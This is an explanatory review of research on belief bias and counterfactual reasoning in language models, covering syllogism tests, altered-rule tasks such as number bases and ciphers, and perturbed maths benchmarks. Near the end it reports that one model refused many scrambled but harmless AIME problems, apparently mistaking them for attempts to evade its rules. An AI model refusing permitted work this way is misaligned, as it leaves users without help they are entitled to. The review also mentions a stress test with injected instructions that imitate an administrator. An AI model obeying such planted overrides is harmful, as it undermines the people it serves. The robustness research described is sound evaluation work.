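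*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, a December 2025 study of 14 models, compares a plain prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt but provides little evidence about the effect of chain of thought. Both prompts told the model to respond with exactly one word, so a model with no hidden thinking had nowhere to reason if it followed that instruction. The models were nearly as accurate with one prompt as with the other. Each prompt produced 6,720 judgements, and the models got 389 items right only with the plain prompt and 374 right only with the chain-of-thought prompt.

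Models that think before their visible answer can obey the instruction and still reason. Four models from 2025 that think by default (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6) scored at least 99%. Their accuracy was only 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on conflict items than on the rest. The gap was 7.5 points for Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large model from July 2025 without a thinking mode.

One thinking model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, released in September 2025, did much worse. It scored 73% overall and had a gap of 28 points, the third largest in the study. The design of the test is a better explanation for this result than severe belief bias.

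Half of the 160 syllogisms use invented words, as in "all blargs are zimons", and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable. Valid nonsense arguments are therefore scored as conflicts between logic and belief, and invalid ones as cases where the two agree. The published totals imply that 58 of the 78 conflict items are valid, but only 18 of the other 82. A model that ignored belief and rejected every argument would score 26% on the conflict items and 78% on the others, which would register as a "belief bias" of 52 points.

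Qwen3-Next-Thinking accepted only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. If it had done this regardless of content, its gap would have been about 30 points, slightly more than the 28 observed. The same calculation accounts for 43 of the 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the largest gap. Gemma 3 27B, however, accepted too many arguments, which alone would have given it a gap of about −25 points. Its actual gap was −14, so it probably did favour believable conclusions.

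It is unclear why Qwen3-Next-Thinking rejected so many valid arguments when much smaller models judge them correctly. Missing answers may be part of the reason. When the study sampled several answers to a question, it recorded "invalid" unless "valid" had more votes, so a reasoning chain that ended before giving a verdict could have counted as a rejection.

### When every right answer is "yes"

A general tendency to accept or reject arguments is an even bigger problem for tests that contain only one kind of item. For *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) built 5,000 valid syllogisms in Japanese whose conclusions contradict common beliefs. The models had to say whether each conclusion follows from the premises, so the right answer was always "yes". The researchers also tested the models on just over 300 belief-conflicting syllogisms from an older collection, NeuBAROCO.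 The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Released | Thinking | BIS | NeuBAROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | Medium effort | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | August 2025 | Medium effort | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | August 2025 | Minimum effort | 69.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | On | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | Off | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | None | 79.5% | 94.0% |
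| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | None | 7.2% | 61.1% |

GPT-5-nano gives the clearest comparison, because its reasoning effort was the only thing that changed. At higher effort, its accuracy rose by 30 points on the new set and 18 on the old one. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the full GPT-5.

However, the 30-point rise may not reflect a fall in belief bias. Every correct answer in the new set is "yes", so a model that accepts every argument would score 100%. If GPT-5-nano at minimum effort also accepted only 69% of valid arguments with *believable* conclusions, its errors would come from poor logic or overcaution rather than belief. To tell these explanations apart, a test would need the same logical forms with believable conclusions, along with invalid arguments to catch models that accept everything. Claude 3 Opus's 7% is ambiguous for the same reason, since the model may have rejected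 the conclusions as unbelievable or rejected any argument with a false premise.

A follow-up test on GPT-4o suggests that its tendency to say "yes" matters. Nguyen and colleagues retested it on 100 syllogisms it had got wrong, using different prompts. It answered 5% correctly when they repeated the original prompt, 87% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, 76% when they warned that logic and belief might conflict, and 65% when they only asked more politely. Polite wording doesn't help with the logic, so some of these gains may come from a general shift towards agreeing.

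The set can also miss real improvements. Thinking made no useful difference to Qwen3-32B here, since the model already scored above 99% without it. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' test, thinking helped the same model mainly to reject invalid arguments, and this set contains none. Nguyen and colleagues also let models explain their answers, so Qwen3-32B may have reasoned in its visible text even with thinking off.

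### Size, length and training

Size explains little of the difference between models. After reasoning, Qwen3-4B had almost no content effect, while Qwen2.5-32B, eight times as large, still had an effect of 0.095. Within the Qwen3 family, the largest model had the largest remaining effect. Size may matter more in ordinary models, since the smallest Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models kept more of their bias than the larger models in those families.

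The best evidence for the effect of training comes from *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 models on several sets of logical problems. One was a distilled model that DeepSeek made in January 2025 by training another of the 11, Llama 3.3 70B, on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.3 70B is an ordinary model from the month before. The two models have the same size and architecture, and the researchers asked both to explain their reasoning step by step.

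On syllogisms, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 96% of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 66% when it was not. The distilled model accepted 99% and 98%, so training on long reasoning reduced the gap from 30 points to one. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, accepted 90% of valid arguments whether or not the conclusion was believable. The nine ordinary models had an average gap of 33 points, even though they also reasoned in steps.

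These gaps are a fairer measure than accuracy on valid, unbelievable arguments alone, because a general tendency to say "yes" affects both figures and largely cancels out. But they measure the content effect only for valid arguments.

The effects of training and length are hard to separate, because a model that learns from R1's reasoning also learns to reason at greater length. Length does seem to matter by itself. GPT-5-nano made far more errors at minimum effort, and Qwen3-14B did worse when researchers cut its answers short. But models don't seem to need much reasoning, since the Qwen3 models lost most of their bias even when asked to think concisely. Some smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, ignored certain wordings of the request to reason and mostly gave their verdicts directly. Those results are not informative about chain-of-thought reasoning when the model wrote none, and Bertolazzi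 and colleagues excluded those runs from one of their analyses.

On short syllogisms, models that have learned to reason at length judge almost entirely by logic when they have room to reason, though belief still has a small effect on Qwen3-32B. The newest thinking models in these experiments date from September 2025, so the results do not cover the much stronger models of 2026.

### Longer arguments from false premises

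Most of Joishy and colleagues' problems are longer than syllogisms or have a different form, and reasoning models did worse on some of them. Joishy's team wrote one set themselves, CounterLogic. Its 1,800 problems are built from nine rules of logic, such as "p or q; not p; therefore q". The researchers replace the letters with statements like "all cats are felines" or "some cats are not felines", and can lengthen an argument by adding intermediate steps.

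Their other datasets came from earlier work. LogicBench contains several types of logical problem, and FOLIO has short narratives that take up to seven steps of reasoning. In KNOT, the model reads a passage that contradicts common knowledge and answers a question about it. In the explicit version the passage states the conflicting fact, while in the implicit version the model has to infer the answer.

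Across all 11 models and six sets, accuracy averaged 72% when the conclusion matched the model's prior knowledge and 58% when it conflicted with it, a gap of 14 points. The gap was largest on syllogisms, at 27 points. The table separates the reasoning models from the rest, and a positive number means lower accuracy on conflicting items. All figures are for valid arguments.

| Test | Nine ordinary models, average gap | Llama 3.3 70B | Its R1 distillation | o3-mini |
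|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 33 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| CounterLogic | 5 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| LogicBench | 19 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| FOLIO | 15 | 27 | 15 | 15 |
| KNOT, explicit | 6 | −8 | −14 | 4 |
| KNOT, implicit | 12 | 7 | 23 | 18 |

Both reasoning models have almost no gap on syllogisms, but on FOLIO their gap is as large as the average for ordinary models. Two features of the data cast doubt on one interpretation of this difference, which is that training keeps belief from affecting their judgments on simple problems but not on longer or more natural arguments.

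Length alone doesn't seem to widen the gap between conflicting and other items. When Joishy and colleagues added steps to the CounterLogic problems, the average gap stayed about the same. Logical form mattered much more. The gap was small for simple rules such as "if p then q; p; therefore q", but exceeded 30 points for the "p or q" rule and for another rule involving negation. These are averages over all 11 models, so they do not show whether reasoning models have the same weakness.

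The larger problem is that the researchers controlled which items conflict with belief only in the syllogisms and CounterLogic. For the other sets, they asked the models whether each conclusion was true and used the answers as labels. The believable and unbelievable items in FOLIO therefore have different stories and different logic, and the unbelievable ones may be harder. On KNOT, the models labelled about 15 items as conflicting for every one that was not, so the figures for believable items rest on few cases. Accuracy on KNOT was also low overall, and on the implicit version o3-mini got only 35% of even the believable items right.

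The results on CounterLogic, which has reliable labels, are encouraging. The gap was four points for the distilled model and two for o3-mini, although the ordinary models averaged only five points.

Individual failures still happen. Joishy and colleagues repeatedly gave one problem to a much smaller R1 distillation, with eight billion parameters. The premises were that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. The question was whether there are any cars that aren't vehicles. The second premise makes the consequence in the first false, so the condition must be false too, and the answer is yes. The model answered no. Its reasoning correctly identified the contradiction but then treated it as irrelevant to whether cars are vehicles.

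The researchers then swapped "cars" and "vehicles". The logic was identical, but the right conclusion was now that some vehicles aren't cars, which is true in the real world. This time the model answered yes. The pair shows that belief bias can survive in a small reasoning model, even when its chain of reasoning contains the decisive step, but it doesn't show how common the bias is.

### Changed facts about drugs

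In practice, people often ask models to reason from a changed fact without supplying all the other relevant facts. In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) tested this with questions about medicine. A drug usually works through a chain of effects. For example, it may block one protein, which reduces the activity of another and so relieves a disease. The researchers changed one link in such chains and asked models whether the drug would still work.

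Some questions removed a link that the drug depends on, and others reversed such a link, so that something the drug normally reduces would increase. The changed link either began at the drug itself or lay further along the chain. The model had to remember the rest of the mechanism in one condition and was given it in the prompt in the other. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both from April 2025, answered at medium reasoning effort. The table shows their accuracy on questions where the change should stop the drug from working or make it harmful.

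| Change | Position of the link | o3, from memory | o3, mechanism supplied | o4-mini, from memory | o4-mini, mechanism supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | At the drug | 91.8% | 100.0% | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| Removed | Further along | 14.6% | 95.7% | 23.0% | 93.0% |
| Reversed | At the drug | 78.8% | 100.0% | 70.6% | 99.3% |
| Reversed | Further along | 32.6% | 87.6% | 30.6% | 88.8% |

When working from memory, both models did very badly if the change lay further along the chain. In those cases, they had to work out how the changed link was connected to the drug, and most of the errors disappeared once the prompt supplied the mechanism. Refusal to accept an unfamiliar fact is a poor explanation for the errors, because removing a link that begins at the drug contradicts medical knowledge just as much, yet both models scored above 90% on those questions.

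Strict scoring also exaggerates the failure. On the hardest questions, the models most often answered that the change only partly blocked the drug, which counted as wrong. In at least one case that answer was justified, because the drug had another route to the disease that was missing from the researchers' database. If "partly blocked" counts as correct, o3's accuracy from memory on links further along the chain rises to 85% for both removed and reversed links, and o4-mini's rises to 83% for removed links and 78% for reversed ones. Mohan and Karaletsos think the true figures lie between the strict and relaxed ones.

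Other answers did explain the new fact away. The antibiotic ceftriaxone works by reducing the activity of a bacterial protein called PBP2. In one question, the drug instead increased that activity in certain patients. o4-mini replied that more PBP2 activity could mean that patients needed a higher dose. But if the drug itself raises the activity, a higher dose should make things worse. The answer makes sense only if the drug still reduces PBP2 activity, contrary to the question's premise.

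This resembles belief bias, but the experiment can't measure how often belief was the cause. It has no matched questions in which the same logic leads to a familiar conclusion, and its control questions are about unrelated proteins, which are probably easier to dismiss. The questions also attribute each change to an experimental drug the patients are taking, so the models never had to assume something impossible. Even with the mechanism supplied, o3 and o4-mini scored 11 to 12 points lower on reversed links further along the chain than on reversed links at the drug. Belief or the difficulty of tracing the effects could explain that gap, and only a test with matched familiar and unfamiliar mechanisms could separate the two.

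## Do reasoning models still do worse on rare versions of common tasks?

Researchers can make the matched comparison that the drug questions lack by changing one rule of a familiar task and leaving the rest alone. Models from 2023 did far worse on these counterfactual variants than on the originals. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first release of o1 in September 2024, scored about the same on both at first, but did worse on the variants when researchers made the tasks harder. Later reasoning models also do well on the easier variants, but there is little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

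### Large drops in 2023

Wu and colleagues took 11 tasks and changed a condition that writers usually assume. They asked for sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 instead of base ten. They described an invented programming language, ThonPy, that is identical to Python except that it counts list positions from one instead of zero. In chess, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. A model that had learned the general method for a task should do about as well on both versions.

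In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and the left digit of a two-digit number counts nines. Adding 7 and 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Adding 2, 6 and the carried 1 makes nine again, so we write another 0 and carry 1, which gives 100. As a check, 27 and 62 in base nine are 25 and 56 in base ten, which add up to 81, or nine nines. A model that replied 89 would be giving the usual base-ten answer, which isn't a valid number in base nine because there is no digit 9.

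The table shows some results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which has no thinking mode, when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed condition | Original | Variant | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 59.6 |
| Working out what a program returns | Lists count from one | 73.5% | 24.8% | 48.7 |
| Placing objects on a grid | East and west swapped | 98.0% | 23.0% | 75.0 |
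| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100.0% | 61.0% | 39.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 34.2 |
| Naming a note in a well-known tune | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 19.4 |
| Judging a logical argument | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 16.1 |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability left there.

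Difficulty does not explain the differences between number bases, although some of these variants may be harder. GPT-4 scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use (60% and 74%), than in bases 9 and 11 (39% and 57%). Yet bases 9 and 11 are closer to ten, and base 16 needs six extra digits.

Chain-of-thought prompting did not reliably improve GPT-4's accuracy. It raised accuracy in base 9 from 23% to 39% but lowered it in base 8 from 82% to 60%. Worked examples helped more. With 16 of them in the prompt, accuracy in base 9 reached 88%, so GPT-4 could mostly follow the procedure after seeing examples.

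Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, give a better-matched comparison. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) decode sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts. It got 82% right with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A shift of two can hardly be harder than both of its neighbours, but it is rarer in text, where shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common. The wrong answers were often fluent. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

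Other pairs had similar results. GPT-4 scored 76% at making a word from the first letters of a list of words and 3% when using the second letters. It converted Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5, add 32) correctly 33% of the time, but scored 0% when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. When translating into Pig Latin, it scored 39% with the usual ending "-ay" and 13% with an invented ending, "-uv". The remaining pair was sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order.

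### o1-preview and the ceiling problem

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview at its default settings on the common and rare versions of five tasks. It scored about the same on both versions of every task. The five earlier models in the comparison had all done much worse on at least some of the rare versions. Because o1-preview always thinks before answering, there is no result without thinking to compare.

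Many of o1-preview's scores were close to 100%, which can hide a remaining gap. Because of this ceiling problem, the recovery may be less complete than it looks. Suppose a model gets one letter in 10,000 wrong with a familiar cipher and one in 1,000 wrong with an unfamiliar one. On seven-letter words it would score 99.9% and 99.3%, a difference that would take a very large test to detect. On 200-letter passages, the same error rates would produce scores of 98% and 82%, making the gap obvious.

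McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting task, every word began with "i", so o1-preview had to compare later letters. It did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. For the ciphers, they compared a shift of 13 with the much rarer shift of 12. o1-preview did about equally well with both when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but it did better with 13 when the message was less predictable.

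Rarity may not fully explain the gap. One way to sort in reverse is to sort normally and then turn the list around, which adds a step. With a shift of 13, unlike any other, a model that goes the wrong way still gets the right answer, because the alphabet has 26 letters and moving 13 places in either direction gives the same letter. The harder tests show that o1-preview's equal scores depended partly on easy material, but not how much of the returning gap is due to unfamiliarity.

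The predictability of the answer had a larger effect than the choice of cipher. Across the cipher messages, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable text to 92% for the most probable. One probable message in the 2023 study was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and its improbable counterpart was "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so this is not a variant drop. GPT-4 had scored 51% on probable messages and 13% on improbable ones, so o1-preview was much more accurate overall, but the gap in percentage points was no smaller. Probable answers also helped o1-preview reverse lists of words, decode Pig Latin and swap articles with the words before them. McCoy and colleagues attribute these effects to the model's training on predicting text.

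### What reasoning tokens add

OpenAI reported how many tokens o1's hidden chain of thought contained. This count can reveal differences in difficulty even when accuracy is close to 100%. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. It also used far more tokens on the rarer cipher than on the common one, though its accuracy was almost the same on both.

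In the other three pairs, the token counts were nearly identical, so the rare version of a task doesn't always take more thinking. The probability of the answer had a more consistent effect. The model tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable in all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied this probability.

A rare variant may need a longer chain of thought because it takes more steps, rather than because it is unfamiliar. For example, a model can often name the first letter of a word directly but may have to spell the word out to find the second. Still, the token counts suggest that o1-preview kept its accuracy on some rare variants by thinking for longer, much as people take longer over syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict.

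### Partial retests on later models

No one appears to have published a rerun of either full set of tasks on the leading models of 2026. Several studies have repeated parts of them, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025.

The most direct retest uses shift ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested many models on 625 seven-letter words, 25 for each of the 25 shifts. With a short prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) decoded 93.6% of the words at low reasoning effort, 97.4% at medium and 98.4% at high. It made ten errors at high effort. Even if all ten were on the 22 uncommon shifts, accuracy would be 98.2% on those and 100% on the three common ones, a drop of 1.8 points. At low effort, the drop could be as large as 7.3 points.

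Ordinary models did worse, with GPT-4o scoring 79.5% and Llama 3.1 405B scoring 44.2%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 54.2%, compared with 80.0% for a thinking version of the same model. However, Chen and colleagues used only words from the most probable group, so they did not test the less predictable text on which o1-preview's gap had returned. The ceiling problem also applies to o3-mini.

Tests that vary the number base range from very easy to very hard. In a small experiment in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), o1-mini (a smaller model released alongside o1-preview) and GPT-4o solved every problem in every base. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models much longer sums, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem.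 The models included OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) and distillations of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025).

Every model solved every base-ten addition at least once. In base 7, the smallest distillation, with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 8% of three-digit additions right on the first attempt but 98% within 32 attempts, so it could evidently do the sums, but not reliably. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest condition, with an average of 40% of problems still unsolved after 32 attempts. For the distillation with seven billion parameters, the unsolved share rose from 6% with three-digit numbers to 74% with four-digit ones. Multiplication takes more steps than addition in any base, so the difference between this 40% and the perfect result for base-ten addition can't be attributed to the base alone. The sums also went well beyond the two-digit additions of Wu and colleagues.

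In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) reran Wu and colleagues' 81 logic problems. The study shows what chain-of-thought prompting can do for five models, none of which is a reasoning model. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, and they took the most common of ten answers.

| Model | Released | Original, no reasoning | Altered, no reasoning | Original, after reasoning | Altered, after reasoning |
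|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | May 2024 | 85.2% | 44.4% | 87.7% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 86.4% | 48.1% | 92.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 84.0% | 65.4% | 87.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 92.6% | 81.5% | 88.9% | 90.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 90.1% | 72.8% | 92.6% | 90.1% |

Without reasoning, every model lost at least 11 points on the altered problems. With reasoning, the drop almost vanished in the two Qwen models and Gemma, but Llama still lost 20 points and Mistral 26. GPT-4 had lost 16 points with chain of thought in 2023. Each of the 81 problems is worth 1.2 points, so the small remaining differences are too small to interpret. The problems had been public for about two years, so newer models may have been trained on them.

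### Programs with altered rules

The largest recent drops come from programming. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models the complete rules of a small programming language and asked what state a program would end in. In one altered version, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". In another, letters from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the familiar symbols, so there was no usual meaning to interfere.

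The best accuracy under the standard rules was about 90%, and scores fell by as much as 40 to 60 points as the rules changed and the programs became more complex. Both changes contributed to the drop. Human-written programs had a median of 19 lines, while automatically generated ones had a median of 794, and a model can make mistakes in a program that long under any rules. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), which asked models whether a program was valid under the rules supplied, also found especially poor performance when models had to override the familiar meanings of symbols.

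*Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on logic programs, where the word "not" can follow different conventions. These conventions give the same answer for some programs and different answers for others, and the prompt named the one to use. Weaker models did well on control programs but scored 30 to 52% on programs of the same size where the default answer was wrong, a drop of up to about 50 points. Making the programs larger had no consistent effect. This is good evidence that the default answer itself, rather than program size, lowered the scores.

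The frontier models in that study were much steadier. The researchers also listed each program's rules in four different orders, which doesn't change the correct answer. Three open models gave inconsistent answers for 54 to 67% of the programs, compared with 0 to 15% for the frontier models, and accuracy differed between the two groups in the same way. Large drops in weaker models are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest current models behave.

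### Where the errors enter

A model might fail a variant because it never picked up the new rule. Wu and colleagues checked for this with much simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. With no step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 answered 90% of these correctly but only 23% of the base-9 additions. On the chess task, it always correctly identified where the knights and bishops started, but its accuracy in judging openings was close to chance. Most of its errors therefore came from misapplying a rule it had picked up.

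Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divide counterfactual reasoning into four stages. The model identifies the variables in a problem, works out how they depend on each other, recognises which one the question changes, and derives the new result. Their data include Wu and colleagues' sums in different number bases, as well as programs to run under a changed coding rule.

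Errors appeared at the first of these stages. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored between 82 and 88 out of 100 for identifying the different kinds of variable in the sums, and between 63 and 69 in the programs. On the programs, all seven models did worst at identifying the intermediate quantities that lie between the changed condition and the result. This is only weak evidence that models lose track in the middle of a calculation, because a model may be able to carry a 1 in base nine without being able to label it as an intermediate variable, as people can.

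Causal counterfactual inference is a separate skill that requires an extra backward step. Vashishtha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model Alibaba released in March 2025, gave fully correct answers to only 41% of problems about programs with three hidden inputs, and o4-mini to only 42%. The two models scored between 55% and 90% on the other three sets of programs.

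## How much accuracy do reasoning models lose on altered mathematics problems?

Mathematics problems allow a finer comparison than number bases or ciphers because researchers can change the wording, the numbers and the method of solution separately. The strongest reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 usually lose a few points of accuracy when a change leaves the answer the same or only puts new numbers into a school problem. Changes that make the usual method fail, or require it in a new setting, have lowered reasoning models' accuracy by about 12 to 24 points, partly because the altered problems are harder.

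### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues published the best-known test, *GSM-Symbolic*, in October 2024. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then generated 50 versions of each question. They also made longer versions with one or two extra clauses that affect the answer, and versions with an extra clause that doesn't.

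In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost to $24. A second added clause takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces it to $18. Each clause changes the answer and also adds work.

The irrelevant clauses do not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted them and answered 185.

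The table shows accuracy for the two o1 models and two ordinary models from 2024. Each model's prompt included eight worked examples.

| Version | o1-preview | o1-mini | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 questions | 96.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| New names and numbers | 92.7% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 79.1% |
| One relevant clause added | 95.4% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 68.1% |
| Two relevant clauses added | 94.0% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 41.8% |
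| Irrelevant clause added | 77.4% | 66.0% | 63.1% | 22.3% |

New numbers made o1-preview slightly less accurate and o1-mini slightly more accurate. Adding relevant clauses hardly affected o1-preview but halved Gemma 2's accuracy. Only irrelevant clauses sharply reduced the accuracy of both o1 models. Compared with the versions that had new names and numbers, o1-preview lost 15 points and o1-mini lost 29.

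Some of these questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, which is a more understandable mistake than one on the kiwi question.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. People still commonly cite the study, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. But the strongest models in the study are from September 2024, and its evidence about problems with changed numbers was weak even then.

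### Why a few points on 100 questions mean little

The significance test in GSM-Symbolic treats a model's score on the 100 original questions as an exact measure of its ability. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the ICLR Blogposts site, that chance affects the scores on both the original and the altered questions.

Take o1-preview's drop from 96.0% to 92.7%. It answered 100 original questions and 5,000 altered ones. If we treat all of these answers as independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance error) is

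$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{100} + \frac{0.927 \times 0.073}{5000}} \approx 0.020$$

or 2.0 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the drop is 3.3 points, give or take 3.9. The true effect could be anything from a slight gain to a loss of seven points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 original questions, and generating more variants would not reduce it. Measuring a score near 95% to within one point takes about 1,800 questions.

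Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, though they defend their own test. They also interpreted the variation in scores across the 50 sets of altered questions as a sign of fragility. For o1-preview, the standard deviation was 1.8 points, which is less than the 2.6 points expected from luck alone if a model had a 92.7% chance of getting each question right on tests of 100 questions.

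Most of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on the altered ones, possibly because the originals had leaked into their training data. However, all 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so if those had easier numbers, every model would benefit. The altered questions do have slightly more three-digit answers.

Newer models show the same small drop. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) found in *GSM-SEM* that accuracy was lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K by 2.2 points for o3 (April 2025), 1.3 points for GPT-5 (August 2025) at medium reasoning effort and 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Even if the effect is real, it is now too small to support a general claim that models cannot reason.

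### New wording, same answer

Singh and colleagues' own test changes the story of a problem but keeps its numbers, calculation and answer. For example, a question about a spreading plague becomes one about a spreading rumour. More thinking reduced GPT-5's losses only slightly. On the new stories, it lost 2.6 points at medium effort and 3.4 at minimal effort. When the questions also had the new numbers from GSM-Symbolic, it scored 7.6 points below its score on the original GSM8K at medium effort and 8.7 below at minimal effort.

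Some of this loss comes from how the team selected questions. They first gave each new question to three other models, including GPT-4o. If the three agreed, the team kept the question only if its wording was moderately similar to the original. This removed many easy questions from the altered set but not from the original one. At the strictest setting, which removed every question on which the three models agreed, the average loss on the combined alterations rose to about 28% of original accuracy.

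The figures for small drops also need some caution. The paper gives GPT-5's loss on new stories as both 2.6 points and 1.6% of its original accuracy. These can't both be right for the same baseline, because losing 2.6 points from any score below 100% is a relative loss of more than 2.6%.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (August 2026) altered the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic to make 4,473 versions at five levels of severity. Some had new wording, spelling mistakes or different formatting, and others had irrelevant sentences or extra background. The scores below give more weight to answers on versions whose text changed more.

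| Alteration | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% |
| New wording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Spelling mistakes and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% |
| Different formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% |
| Extra background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% |

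The two reasoning models, o4-mini (April 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), were almost unaffected by any alteration except conflicting instructions. The strongest of these instructions imitated an administrator ordering the model to override the task, so this alteration tests which instructions a model follows more than its mathematical ability.

Irrelevant sentences lowered o4-mini's accuracy by 1.4 points, while Mirzadeh and colleagues' irrelevant clauses had lowered o1-mini's by 29. The newer distractions may be milder, since GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model from July 2024, lost 21 points on the newer test and 38 on the older one. But 21 points is still a large loss, so milder distractions alone are unlikely to explain o4-mini's result.

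Much stranger changes to the text separate the best commercial models from open ones. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambles AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, such as reversing words, mixing two problems together letter by letter, or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. The mathematics and the answers stay the same, and the prompt explains how to undo nearly every change.

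| Model | Thinking | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | Highest effort | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Setting not given | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Highest effort | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 (2025) | Always on | 47% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B (2025) | Always on | 53% |

Claude lost accuracy mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Refusals don't help someone who wants the problems solved, but they are weak evidence about whether the model could have solved them.

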